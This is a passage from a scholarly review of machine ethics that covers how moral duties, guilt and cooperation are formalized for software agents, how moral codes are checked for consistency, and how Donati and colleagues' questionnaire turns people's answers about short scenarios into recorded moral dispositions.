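He first tried to implement "thou shalt not kill". To follow this rule, the agent has to forecast what each of its plans would bring about and drop those that lead to a forbidden state. Giving it a plan for not killing that takes priority over its other plans wouldn't work, because not killing isn't an action, and even drinking coffee would count as a way of doing it. Shooting and strangling both count as killing because of their outcome, and nobody could list every act with that outcome, so the agent can't rely on a list of forbidden acts either.

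Wiegel points out that this makes prohibitions harder to implement than positive duties. An agent that ought to save a life needs to know only one way to do so, while an agent that must not kill has to recognize every action that would kill. The privacy duty raises the same problem, because it forbids letting z know something without listing the ways she could find out. If Anna's assistant tells the whole queue that it is making room for someone with a disability, it reveals a fact about the man behind her, even though "swap places" does not look like a disclosure. Wiegel concludes that his method is practical only in narrow fields, where designers can work out each plan's effects in advance.

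Life insurance is one such field. In his test case, a client applies for a policy on a form with personal, product and medical parts. The medical part goes only to the insurer's medical department. If it leaves a question open, the insurer's physician may ask the client's own physician, but only about matters the client has consented to in writing. Conflicts arise when, for example, the client's physician notices a false answer on a matter outside the consent, or the client puts the medical part in the wrong envelope.

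Wiegel modelled both the people and the information as agents. A medical file is an agent that answers requests for its contents and, when they change, informs whoever has a right to know. He found that he could program all the roles, rights and duties. The individual plans were simple, and their conditions usually had one to four variables, but the connections between plans soon became hard to keep track of. Turning information into agents gave more control over where it went, but it also required much more communication.

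These findings are about whether such a system can be built. Wiegel did not compare it with ordinary access controls or count the leaks it prevented. He did unexpectedly notice a moral difference between a request for information and a change in the data. The program can treat the two in much the same way, but a person who makes a request already knows there is something to ask about. Someone whose file changes may not know the file exists, and so depends entirely on others to do their duty.

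### An experiment on voting

Wiegel's other experiment tests a claim by the economist John Harsanyi. An act utilitarian chooses the act with the best consequences, given what everyone else does. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if all rule utilitarians followed it. Harsanyi imagines an important measure that 1,000 people favour and 800 will vote against. Voting is a slight nuisance. If the 1,000 are act utilitarians, each votes only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because otherwise her vote isn't decisive, so hardly anyone votes and the measure fails. If they are rule utilitarians, they all vote and it passes.

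When Wiegel tried to program this, he found that Harsanyi does not explain how the act utilitarians form their expectations. If each of them has to know what the others intend before she can form an intention, none of them can form one. He therefore gave every agent an initial inclination to vote or stay away, and let agents in random groups pay a small fee to ask one another about their intentions. He also tried three decision rules. Under Harsanyi's rule, an agent votes only if her vote is exactly decisive. The second rule adds a margin for uncertainty. Under the third, agents keep to their original intention if the result looks close, stay away if victory looks safe, and vote if defeat looks likely.

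Each agent received 50 points if her side won and she hadn't voted, 40 if it won and she had voted, 10 if it lost and she hadn't voted, and 0 if it lost and she had voted. Under Harsanyi's rule, the act utilitarians never won, even when they were in the majority. Under the third rule, with a margin of about 3.5 votes, they almost always won when they were in the majority, whatever the size of the population.

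In one series of six votes, 48 act utilitarians faced 32 rule utilitarians. After deducting the points they spent on information, the act utilitarians averaged 243 points each, slightly more than the 240 a rule-utilitarian majority would have scored. But they shared the work less fairly. The best-off agent had 288 points, which is possible only if her side won all six votes and she never voted. The worst-off had 228, the score of someone who voted every time.

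This may not count much against Harsanyi. Wiegel admits that the third rule is hard to justify as rational, because it makes agents vote when they expect to lose. He also raises the threshold. In Harsanyi's example, 800 people vote against, so the 801st vote is decisive. Wiegel's version of the rule sets the threshold at 901 votes, a majority of everyone entitled to vote. His 48 agents likewise aimed for about 41 votes out of 80. Their scores imply that they won with about 36 on average, so aiming too high probably helped them.

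Harsanyi's act utilitarian cares about everybody's welfare, but Wiegel's formula for her maximizes only her own. In the series of six votes, an agent who counts only her own points should vote if her chance of being decisive is more than one in four. If she counts the points of all 48 people on her side, the threshold falls to one in 192. Even if each of the 32 opponents lost 40 points and she counted those losses too, it would be only one in 64. A real act utilitarian would therefore vote under a good deal of uncertainty, and the rules with a margin may be closer to the theory than the strict rule.

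Wiegel thinks a computer experiment can expose a moral theory's hidden assumptions, show what the theory implies in cases too complex to work out by hand, and provide evidence for or against it. He compares the programmed agent to a laboratory rat, which is informative about biochemistry even though it is not a human patient. The voting experiment clearly exposed a hidden assumption, since Harsanyi's argument does need an account of what voters know. The case for treating the experiment as evidence is weaker, because the result depended on decision rules, margins and inclinations that Wiegel had to supply. He writes at one point that a theory which no procedure could carry out "cannot be a proper theory", but later makes the more defensible claim that a theory nobody can implement is deficient, though not necessarily wrong.

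### Desires, moral values and guilt

In Wiegel's chain, a belief about duty leads directly to a desire. *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (Lorini 2017) instead treats desires and moral values as separate inputs that together determine an agent's preferences. A number called moral sensitivity sets how much the values count. At zero the agent prefers whatever is more pleasant, and at the maximum whatever is morally better. Preferences in Lorini's logic of evaluation, however, come from values alone. Lorini contrasts the 2017 theory with Sen's proposal that a moral outlook is a ranking of whole preference orderings, so that Anna could prefer to be someone who prefers to swap.

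One of Lorini's theorems states when desire is sure to win. Suppose that an agent desires φ with strength k and ψ with strength g, and has moral sensitivity m. She prefers φ to ψ if

(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g

for every value h on the scale. The term m × h is the most that morality could add in favour of ψ. Let the scale run from 0 to 10, and suppose that Anna desires to keep her place with strength 8 and to swap with strength 3. If her sensitivity is 2, the left side is 8 × 8 = 64 and the right side is at most 2 × 10 + 8 × 3 = 44, so she prefers to keep her place whatever her values are. If her sensitivity is 5, the left side is 40 and the right side can reach 65, so the answer depends on her values. A matching theorem covers agents whose values are sure to win.

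This would let an assistant record that Anna thinks swapping is better but prefers not to do it. The assistant could also choose whether to act on her preferences as they are or as they would be if she were more sensitive to her values, a choice that a record of her behaviour does not offer.

Lorini defines guilt separately, in game theory. Each outcome s has a degree of ideality, I(s), and each agent i has a sensitivity to the norm, κ_i. Agent i's guilt is κ_i times the difference in ideality between the most ideal outcome she could have achieved, given what the others did, and the actual outcome. She chooses as if her guilt were subtracted from her payoff.

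Lorini's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The ideality of an outcome is here the payoff of whoever does worst, a fairness norm that Lorini takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who defects against a cooperator leaves the worst-off player with 0 when cooperating would have left that player with 3. If κ is 1, the defector's guilt is 3 and her 5 points are worth only 2, so she does better to cooperate. Cooperation is the better reply to a cooperator if κ is greater than (5 − 3)/3, or two thirds. If the other player defects, defecting is still the better reply.

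However, the definition also makes the victim guilty. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, and if she had defected too, the worst payoff would have been 1. She therefore has a guilt of 1 for letting someone exploit her, which may be regret or annoyance but is not what most people mean by guilt. The definition also leaves out belief. If Anna keeps her place without knowing about the man in the wheelchair, the formula assigns her the same guilt as if she had seen him.

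Lorini reports that in simulations of repeated games with learning agents, those more sensitive to the fairness norm gained more in the long run, and that simulated evolution selected for fairly high sensitivity. These results suggest that a guilty conscience can benefit an agent in the right kind of population, but they do not establish that the norm is good.

### Dispositions that other programs can read

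Cooperation is safer if players can recognise each other's dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that this can make it rational to be moral. He compared a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever benefits her most on each occasion, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If others can judge people's dispositions well enough, they will cooperate with the constrained maximiser and avoid the straightforward one, so the constrained maximiser does better over time.

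Peter Danielson tested this in *Artificial Morality* (1992) with players written in Prolog that could examine one another's programs. The simplest version of Gauthier's player fails because it checks whether the other player will cooperate by running that player's program, which in turn runs the first player's program, and neither ever reaches a decision. Wiegel cites this kind of result as a success for computer experiments because it exposed a gap in the theory. A player can avoid the loop by comparing program texts and cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then it defects against equally cooperative programs whose text differs. Danielson also devised a player that cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. It scores well by exploiting players that cooperate unconditionally, which is hard to call moral.

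*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and others, replaces running the other program with proving something about it. Their basic agent cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This looks as circular as before, but two such agents do cooperate. Let a mean that the first cooperates and b that the second does, and let □ now mean "it is provable that". The proof is short:

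1. By design, a is true if and only if □b, and b is true if and only if □a.
2. Suppose □(a ∧ b). Then □a and □b, and so by line 1 both b and a are true.
3. So □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), and this is itself provable.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if □p → p is provable, then p is provable.
5. So a ∧ b is provable. Each agent finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

If the other program always defects, a sound proof system contains no proof that it cooperates, so the agent defects too. Two agents of this kind can each prove that the other cooperates, even if their programs look quite different. Each agent needs the other's full source code and enough time to search for proofs, and the code an agent shows must be the code it runs. If Anna's assistant could display a generous profile and act on a selfish one, other assistants would have no reason to read the displayed profile.

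### Testing a moral code for contradictions

Wiegel found most of his problems by trying to write programs. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a way to find some of them earlier. Its framework, LogiKEy, translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, a very expressive form of classical logic for which good theorem provers already exist. The translation expresses each operator's possible-worlds definition as a classical formula about worlds, which these provers can handle. For system E, a logic of conditional obligation, the translation takes about 30 lines.

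A designer can then write a moral or legal code in the chosen logic and query it. Provers search for proofs, while a model finder searches for a situation in which all the rules are true. If it finds one, the code is consistent.

The main example comes from European data protection law:

1. One ought to process personal data lawfully.
2. If someone has processed data unlawfully, one ought to erase it.
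3. If the data has been processed lawfully, one ought to keep it, because of an agreement with the customer.
4. Someone has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, these lines imply that one ought to erase Peter's data and ought not to erase it, the same kind of contradiction as in Chisholm's example about the man and his neighbours. Benzmüller and colleagues used the prover to check whether anyone ought to kill Mary, another person named in the file, and it found a proof. They then wrote the same rules as conditional obligations in system E. The model finder produced a situation in which all the rules are true, and another in which they are true and nobody ought to kill Mary.

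So the fault lay with the logic, and a designer who had only the first result might have wrongly rewritten the law. But the test checks only consistency, so a code that required companies to keep unlawfully processed data and sell it could also pass.

LogiKEy can also check an argument for a moral theory. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized the argument step by step, and the provers helped them find and repair minor flaws. The conclusion follows from their version of the premises, but critics of Gewirth can still reject those premises.

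The tools work less well with the operator that DEAL needs for actions. A student embedded a temporal version of "seeing to it that", but the model finder produced no useful results because it searches only finite models and the logic requires infinite ones. A designer could still prove that a privacy code in such a logic is contradictory, but it would be harder to confirm that the code is consistent.

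### When the formula and the program differ

A consistent formula does not guarantee that the agent will behave as the formula specifies. In one of the propositions he defended with his thesis, Wiegel states that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing the required moral behaviour". He uses DEAL to specify what the agents should do, then programs them by hand in JACK and Java, with no proof that the programs match the specification.

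DEAL has separate operators for knowledge and belief, but Wiegel's program stores both in the same tables. In DEAL, one can only know what is true, so a physician who tells an insurer something false about a patient does not break the formula, because the insurer gains no knowledge. A program that treats knowledge as belief would stop the physician. An agent can violate an obligation in DEAL, but in Wiegel's basic design an obligation is a plan that runs whenever its conditions hold, so the agent cannot disobey it. Wiegel added a level at which agents choose between conflicting plans. If the designer has not ranked the plans, the agent tries them in the order they appear in the program, and that order may decide a moral conflict.

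There are also simple mistakes. A sample program informs a patient when his blood sugar is above 20, but the explanation beneath it says that the plan applies below a threshold. The published formula for the privacy duty puts the two arguments of "Physician" in the opposite order from the duty to inform. Taken literally, it forbids patients to disclose facts about their doctors. A theorem prover would not correct such mistakes, as a human reader does without noticing.

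Wiegel answers the general worry by appealing to functional equivalence, which requires only that an implementation behave like the thing it models. That is reasonable, but someone has to check that it does, and he checked by running examples. LogiKEy narrows the gap between the implementation and what it models by having the prover do the reasoning. Benzmüller and colleagues also prove that their translation of system E is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid. They also recommend benchmark tests, since a proof on paper does not guarantee that the software works. Neither the proof nor the tests show that the formulas capture the law, or that "processed unlawfully" is true of the right data.

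These questions matter for agents built on language models, which do not come with a table of beliefs or a list of plans. The LogiKEy design could accommodate such an agent, because a separate ethical reasoner checks each action the planner proposes against an explicit code before the agent acts. Benzmüller and colleagues say that it makes no difference whether the planner uses symbols or a trained network. In the 2025 tool for debugging SLEEC rules, a conventional checker finds the conflict between two rules, and a language model then explains it in ordinary words to the people who wrote them. A mistake by the language model can therefore make the explanation wrong, but it does not affect whether the conflict exists.

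Relying on a language model to describe an action's effects before the check is riskier. If the model proposes to "send the file to the claims team", someone or something has to recognize that this would reveal a patient's diagnosis to an insurer. If the same model writes the description and leaves out the diagnosis, the reasoner will approve an action that breaks the rule, even though it reasons correctly from the description.

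## From a person's answer to a recorded disposition

An agent can apply a rule to an action only if someone has described the action in the rule's terms, and recording a person's dispositions requires the same kind of description. In the model that Donati and colleagues published in 2026, the designers of a questionnaire write this description in advance. A respondent reads a short scenario, chooses an action and rates her reasons. A program compares her ratings with the designers' ratings of that action and records a disposition if the two are similar enough.

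### Settings and menus

In one of the thirteen scenarios, the respondent is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Does she stop and help him? In another, ripe fruit hangs on the trees of a private park. The gate is open and nobody is around. Does she go in and take a piece?

Respondents see only this text, but the designers also store each setting as a list of features. The features they mark true for the park are "private property", "no one observing", "presence of access control", "access control not activated" and "presence of desirable object". For the post office, they are "public service place", "readiness to leave", "broken queue management system" and "chaotic situation".

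The post-office list leaves out that someone needs help. Donati and colleagues offer the list only as an illustration, but they also say that a helpful person is one who helps in "need help" situations, and their 2024 paper included the clerk's need among the stimuli. An assistant given only the list's four features could not tell this post office from one where the machine is broken and the crowd is restless but three clerks have everything under control.

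The designers also store the menu, which for the park is "grab" and "not grab".

### Four ratings for each action

The designers then give each action on the menu an action denotation, four ratings from 1 to 5 that describe it morally. The four parameters combine two distinctions:

| | Consequences | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1. Consequences for others | 3. Social norms |
| Personal | 2. Consequences for me | 4. Personal experience |

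The consequences column is meant to reflect consequentialist ethics, and the rules column deontological ethics. Donati and colleagues do not favour either. With five possible values for each parameter, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible denotations. They suggest these:

| Action and setting | Others | Me | Norms | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a fruit, private park | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Do not grab, private park | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
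| Grab a fruit, public park | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Help the clerk, post office | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

An action's denotation can vary by setting. Grabbing a fruit conflicts less with social norms if the park is public, so the third rating rises from 1 to 3.

The meaning of the numbers is not obvious. Donati and colleagues define the first parameter as whether the action has consequences for others. Read literally, this should give grabbing a fruit a higher score than leaving it, since the owner loses a fruit only if someone grabs it. But grabbing is rated 1 and leaving is rated 5. The ratings make more sense as the strength of a reason for each action, since concern for others is a strong reason to leave the fruit and hardly any reason to take it. The respondent also rates reasons, so on this reading the program can compare the two sets of ratings directly.

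A disposition links a setting and a set of denotations to one denotation from that set. For someone who would take the fruit, it is

park setting, {(1, 4, 1, 3), (5, 2, 5, 4)} ↦ (1, 4, 1, 3).

Donati and colleagues leave the words "grab" and "not grab" out of this record so that the disposition can apply to other actions with similar ratings. As a result, two actions on the same menu must have different ratings. If a menu offered a donation to either of two similar charities, the designers would have to find some moral difference between them, or the record could not show which one the person chose.

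### Parameters 3 and 4 changed meaning

Anyone who reads the earlier papers alongside the 2026 one should check which parameters the numbers refer to. The questionnaire comes from Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, and its last two parameters were different:

| | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 questionnaire | personal experiences | respect for the law |
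| 2024 paper | personal experiences | the law |
| 2026 paper | social norms | personal experience |

Personal experience moved from third place to fourth, and social norms replaced the law. The replacement suits soft ethics, but a person may rate the law and social norms differently. For example, picking fruit through an open gate may be illegal in a village where everybody does it, and a villager could then rate the law 5 and social norms 1 as reasons for not picking the fruit. Swapping the last two columns of old survey data therefore doesn't convert it into data for the new model.

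The first two parameters also changed, though less visibly. In 2024, Donati and colleagues reworded them to refer to *positive* effects on others and on oneself. The 2026 version refers only to consequences, so a rating of 5 could mean either that the respondent hoped to bring them about or that they hoped to avoid them.

### What the 2024 version left to an oracle

In both versions, the program records a disposition only if the respondent's reasons fit her choice. The 2024 paper assigned this judgement to a function called SOUNDJ, for "sound justification". Donati and colleagues called it an oracle. They assumed that it existed and that a computer could run it, but they did not say how it would work. They did specify its verdicts on four people in the post office:

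| Respondent | Helps the clerk? | Rating for consequences for others | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 4 | sound |
| b | no | 1 | sound |
| c | yes | 1 | not sound |
| d | no | 4 | not sound |

The oracle checks only consequences for others because the designers intended the scenario to test that parameter. The fruit scenario tests respect for the law. Someone who takes the fruit and gives the law a low rating is classed as "law defying", while someone who takes it and gives the law a high rating is assigned no disposition.

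The questionnaire did not mark which answer a high rating supports, so a program could not tell. Concern for others supports "yes" in the post office, for example, while respect for the law supports "no" in the park. Donati and colleagues named this missing information as the main obstacle to writing the function.

The 2024 version also generalized very broadly. It sorted scenarios into 2⁴ = 16 categories according to which of the four parameters they involved, and it applied a preference from one scenario to every other scenario in its category. So a person's answer about fruit would have determined her disposition in any scenario, however serious, that involved only the law.

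The 2026 version has no categories. It solves the problem of direction by giving each action its own denotation, so "not grab" has four ratings just as "grab" does. The program no longer needs information about which answer is positive, because it compares the respondent's reasons with the ratings of the action she chose. Donati and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that designers could supply the missing information. The designers now make the moral judgement that the oracle would have made when they set the ratings, and the program only does arithmetic.

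### The similarity test

The respondent's justification consists of her own ratings of the four parameters, again from 1 to 5. To compare it with a denotation, the program adds up the smaller of the two ratings for each parameter and divides this by the sum of the larger ones. The result, called the Jaccard–Ruzicka index, is 1 if the two sets of ratings are identical. With ratings from 1 to 5, it cannot be lower than 4/20 = 0.2.

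An answer is consistent if the index is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the designers choose. In the example that Donati and colleagues work through, ε is 0.3, so the index must be above 0.7. The respondent would grab a fruit, and her justification is (1, 5, 1, 5):

| | Others | Me | Norms | Experience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denotation of "grab" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| Her justification | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | |
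| Smaller rating | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Larger rating | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The index is 9/12 = 0.75, so the program records the disposition to choose (1, 4, 1, 3). If she had given the same reasons in the order of the 2023 questionnaire, with experience third, her ratings would have been (1, 5, 5, 1). The index would then have been 7/14 = 0.5, and the program would have recorded nothing.

Her ratings determine whether the program stores a disposition, but the record contains the designers' denotation, not her ratings. Suppose a mother takes a fruit because her child is hungry, and rates the reasons (4, 4, 1, 3). She also scores 9/12, so she gets the same record, including a 1 for consequences for others. An assistant with access only to these records would treat her and the first respondent alike, although the mother might leave the fruit if her child had eaten.

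### How many answers pass

Donati and colleagues do not report how many of the 625 possible justifications would pass their test. The figures about the test that follow were calculated for this report from their formula and suggested ratings, with a tolerance of 0.3.

For someone who chooses "grab", 51 justifications pass (about 8 per cent), compared with 162 (about 26 per cent) for someone who chooses "not grab". No justification passes for both actions, and 412 pass for neither. If people filled in the ratings at random, the program would record a disposition about three times as often for those who leave the fruit as for those who take it.

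The imbalance comes from dividing one sum by another. The ratings of "grab" add up to only 9, so a few extra points make a large proportional difference. Three extra points give 9/12 = 0.75, which passes, but four give 9/13 = 0.69, which fails. The ratings of "not grab" add up to 16, and two of them are already at the maximum, so a respondent can add at most four points, which gives 16/20 = 0.8. Someone who hurries through the questionnaire and ticks 5 every time therefore passes if she leaves the fruit but fails, with 9/20 = 0.45, if she takes it. Ticking 4 every time gives the same results, with scores of 0.78 and 0.56.

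This means that the same amount of carelessness, or of disagreement with the designers, is more likely to erase an answer in favour of taking the fruit. Real profiles need not be skewed by a factor of three, since real respondents do not answer at random. The program could largely avoid the imbalance by adding up the differences between the ratings and accepting a total of up to three points. With that test, 62 justifications would pass for "grab" and 58 for "not grab". The respondent in the worked example would still pass, since her ratings differ from the denotation by exactly three points. Donati and colleagues present their index only as a candidate, and nothing else in the model depends on it.

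The test also rejects one of their own examples. To illustrate the four parameters, they describe a person who helps the clerk and gives the reasons (5, 2, 2, 5). They take the last rating to mean that she expects some gratification from helping, and expect her to behave similarly in similar situations. But they also propose (5, 2, 4, 1) as the denotation of helping. Comparing the two gives an index of 10/16 = 0.625, so she would get no disposition at the tolerance they use for the fruit. The 2024 oracle would have accepted her, because she helps and gives consequences for others the top rating.

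If the woman who took the private fruit would also take public fruit for the same reasons, (1, 5, 1, 5), her index for the public park is 9/14 = 0.64. The program would then record her as disposed to take fruit from a private park but not from a public one, even though taking public fruit is less objectionable. This happens because her low rating for norms matches the denotation of an act that breaks them, but not that of an act that is nearly acceptable. She might well change her ratings for the public park, but she would have no particular reason to.

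Donati and colleagues also make a small mistake in describing the strictest setting. With ε at 0, no answer would produce a disposition, because the index would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. They write that only perfectly justified answers would produce one, although their formal definition excludes 0. A designer who wants only perfect matches can set ε to 0.05, because two different sets of ratings never score more than 19/20. With ε at 1, every answer passes, as they say.

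### Who should rate the actions

Everything so far depends on the designers' ratings. Donati and colleagues assume for simplicity that these ratings are objective, but add that in practice the model's users could have their own.

It is hard to see how the ratings could be objective. How far grabbing a fruit breaks social norms is at least partly a fact about a community, but how much concern for others counts against it is a moral question that people with different moral views will answer differently. The project set out to describe people's morality without judging it, but someone has to answer that moral question before the program can record anything.

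Ratings that look natural to a designer may not match what respondents have in mind. Alfieri and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the 76 people who refused the fruit rated consequences for themselves 3.76 on average, whereas the denotation has a 2. These respondents may have been thinking about getting caught.

Asking several people instead of one designer would help, but they will often disagree, especially about reasons. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), human annotators decided yes or no on whether to report someone. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They were unanimous in 61 per cent of cases. They agreed less about which moral foundations, such as loyalty, were at stake, and denotations are closer to that question than to the yes-or-no decision.

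One way to handle the disagreement is to record it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the moral judgements of people and language models, treats the majority's verdict as a practical reference point, not the moral truth, and also keeps the distribution of reasons people chose. A designer could likewise keep the distribution of ratings for "grab" and accept a justification if it is close to the ratings of any sizeable group. That would allow for both the hungry child and the greedy adult, and the program could store which group the respondent resembled.

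The respondent could also rate the actions herself before choosing one. The test would then check her choice against her own ratings, so it could detect a careless answer without judging her morality. This would add eight ratings per scenario, or 104 over the whole questionnaire, to the 52 she already gives. Her denotations would also be hard to compare with anyone else's, and someone would still have to rate the actions in situations she had not seen.

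### Whether four parameters are enough

Donati and colleagues accept that their parameters leave things out, and consider this partly an advantage. The more finely a model distinguishes between actions, the less it can generalize from one to another. A fifth parameter would raise the number of possible denotations from 625 to 3,125, and fewer situations would closely resemble each other.

People draw on many different values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) extracted the values that people and language models mentioned when they explained their judgements of real-world dilemmas. The ten most common values made up 35.2 per cent of the mentions by people and 81.6 per cent of those by models. Four parameters may still be enough, since each can cover many values. Consequences for others, for example, could include kindness, loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers.

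But combining them can lead an assistant to make the wrong choice. Suppose Ben and Carla would both keep quiet about a colleague who leaves work early, Ben out of loyalty to a friend and Carla because the colleague has a sick parent to look after. Both might give the reasons (5, 2, 2, 3), and both would get the same disposition. If the next colleague is a stranger with a sick parent, Carla would presumably keep quiet again, but Ben might not. The designers could add "the colleague is a friend" to the setting, but they would have to think of it themselves, since Ben's answer would not mention the friendship.

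The parameter for personal experience has a different problem. Alfieri and colleagues found that people rated it highly in almost every scenario, whichever action they chose, and concluded that it was not very informative. They planned to split it into one parameter for the satisfaction of having made the choice and another for how the choice makes a person look to others. The 2026 model still uses a single parameter. A designer who rates an action low on experience, as in the post office scenario, should therefore expect to lose answers. A helper who agrees with the designers about everything else but rates experience 5 has an index of 12/16 = 0.75. If she also rates norms one point lower than they do, her index falls to 11/16 = 0.69 and she fails.

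Donati and colleagues emphasize that the sets of parameters and ratings are easy to replace without changing the rest of the model. Finding better sets requires experiments, and a good set would have to distinguish between people who later act differently.

### Answers that leave no record

When an answer fails the test, the program leaves the respondent's profile as it would be if she had skipped the question, even though she has said what she would do.

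This is sensible if she misread the scenario or ticked boxes at random, but the program cannot distinguish either case from an unusual moral view. Respondent d in the 2024 paper refuses to help the clerk and gives consequences for others a high rating, so the oracle would reject her answer. Yet she may be refusing out of concern for others, because she believes that a second person handing out numbers would produce duplicates and make the queue worse. Under the 2026 version, her answer passes only if the designers thought of that reason when they rated "not help".

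People whose morality differs from the designers' are the most likely to lose their answers this way. A personal profile is most useful to them, since a standard one would fit everyone else fairly well. Losing their answers also fits poorly with the questionnaire's aims. Alfieri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not regard a high rating on any parameter as the best or even a good justification, and that they wanted to respect people's preferences "whatever they are".

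A rejected answer can be informative when the reasons behind it are unexpected. For example, the stingy employee gives to office collections to impress his manager. If the designers rate giving high on others and low on oneself, his honest justification fails. Rejecting it is correct if the record would have made him look generous. But an assistant that pays his bills could use the information that he gives only when someone is watching.

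When an answer fails the test, the designers have good reason to ask the respondent what she meant, but only weak reason to discard her answer. The program could store her choice with her own ratings and mark it as unconfirmed, which would take four more numbers per scenario. The designers could instead set ε to 1 and accept every answer, as Donati and colleagues allow, but this would also count careless answers.

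### Language models as describers

People can write settings and ratings by hand for thirteen scenarios, but an assistant that meets new situations every day needs a program to describe them. A language model is the obvious candidate. *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the model as an "extraction oracle" that turns a text into facts expressed with a fixed set of predicates. A conventional logic program then reasons from those facts. Unlike the earlier oracle, this one has performance that researchers can measure.

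Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested part of this task in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models to pick out the morally relevant features of short scenarios, and hundreds of people to compare the results with the best answers from members of the public. On twelve scenarios from earlier research, the raters preferred four of the models to the human answers. On twelve new scenarios, written with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed, no model did better than the public and three did significantly worse. Professional philosophers did about as well as everyone else.

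The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may perform better. The contrast between the two sets of scenarios still matters, because the L'Aquila questionnaire resembles the easier set. Its scenarios are three lines long, contain few irrelevant details and use words such as "messy". A good score on them would not show that a model could find the same features in a long exchange of messages with a booking system.

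*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) comes closer to filling in a setting. In it, language models extracted the relevant factors from written cases for a program that reasons from precedents. Accuracy was about 0.80 when the earlier case was relevant, and the responses were unstable. Even a model that was right 95 per cent of the time about each of twenty features would get the whole list right only 36 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent.

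Full logical formulas are harder for language models to write. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined 3,000 of their translations of text into logic. Only 692, or 23.1 per cent, were correct, and 1,288 were so malformed that a program could not parse them. The texts were not about morality, and a model filling in a setting should do considerably better because a list of true-or-false features is much simpler than a formula with quantifiers.

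Letting another model do the checking is risky. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system for translating mathematical statements. A language model rated its translations 97 per cent accurate, but people who checked the same translations by hand found 67 per cent correct.

The instructions given to a model can also predetermine the result. In the experiments in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model reads a text, extracts its moral dilemmas and encodes each one as true-or-false variables with two competing duties. The prompt instructs it that the duties should be mutually exclusive whenever possible. The model might therefore describe a conflict where a thoughtful person would find a way to fulfil both duties.

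For the ratings, the most relevant evidence concerns social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, then asked four models to predict the average ratings. The predictions accounted for 82 to 91 per cent of the variation. GPT-4.5's unrounded estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since only they were trying to predict the average.

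The average errors were between 0.68 and 0.87 points, which would be only 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A few errors were much larger. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, perhaps because it did not account for hymns and prayers. The models also tended to err in the same direction, so averaging several models' predictions would not remove these mistakes. They predicted what Americans in general think, which suits an objective denotation but not an individual one.

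The other parameters may be more difficult. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of moral violations with people's. The models ranked the violations in roughly the same order as people did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more mildly. A model that rated actions for the questionnaire might therefore exaggerate consequences for others and underrate traditional norms, and respondents who disagreed with it would be more likely to fail the test.

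Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) examined posts in which models had detected much more moral content than human annotators. An independent expert agreed with the models in most of these cases. A model could therefore help a designer find overlooked features, even if people decide the final ratings.

They would need to check those ratings one by one, because an individual record can be wrong even when the average error is small. If a model rated the norms parameter two points too high for the private park, "grab" would change from (1, 4, 1, 3) to (1, 4, 3, 3). The woman who gave the reasons (1, 5, 1, 5) would then score 9/14, and her profile would contain nothing about the fruit.

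## Using recorded dispositions in a new situation

The L'Aquila questionnaire yields at most thirteen dispositions per person, one for each scenario, and fewer if some answers fail the similarity test. An assistant has to use these few records to choose actions in situations that the questionnaire did not cover. Donati and colleagues call the part of the program that does this a manifestation mechanism. It takes the stored dispositions, the new setting and the denotations of the actions on the new menu, and returns one of those denotations. Since no two actions on a menu share a denotation, the result identifies which action to carry out.

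If the new setting and menu both match a stored disposition exactly, the mechanism returns the recorded choice. Exact matches will hardly ever happen. The 625 possible denotations give 625 × 624 / 2 = 195,000 menus of two actions. Thirteen answers cover at most one in 15,000 of these, even before we count settings. Real menus probably cluster in a small part of this range, but a difference of one point in one rating prevents a match.

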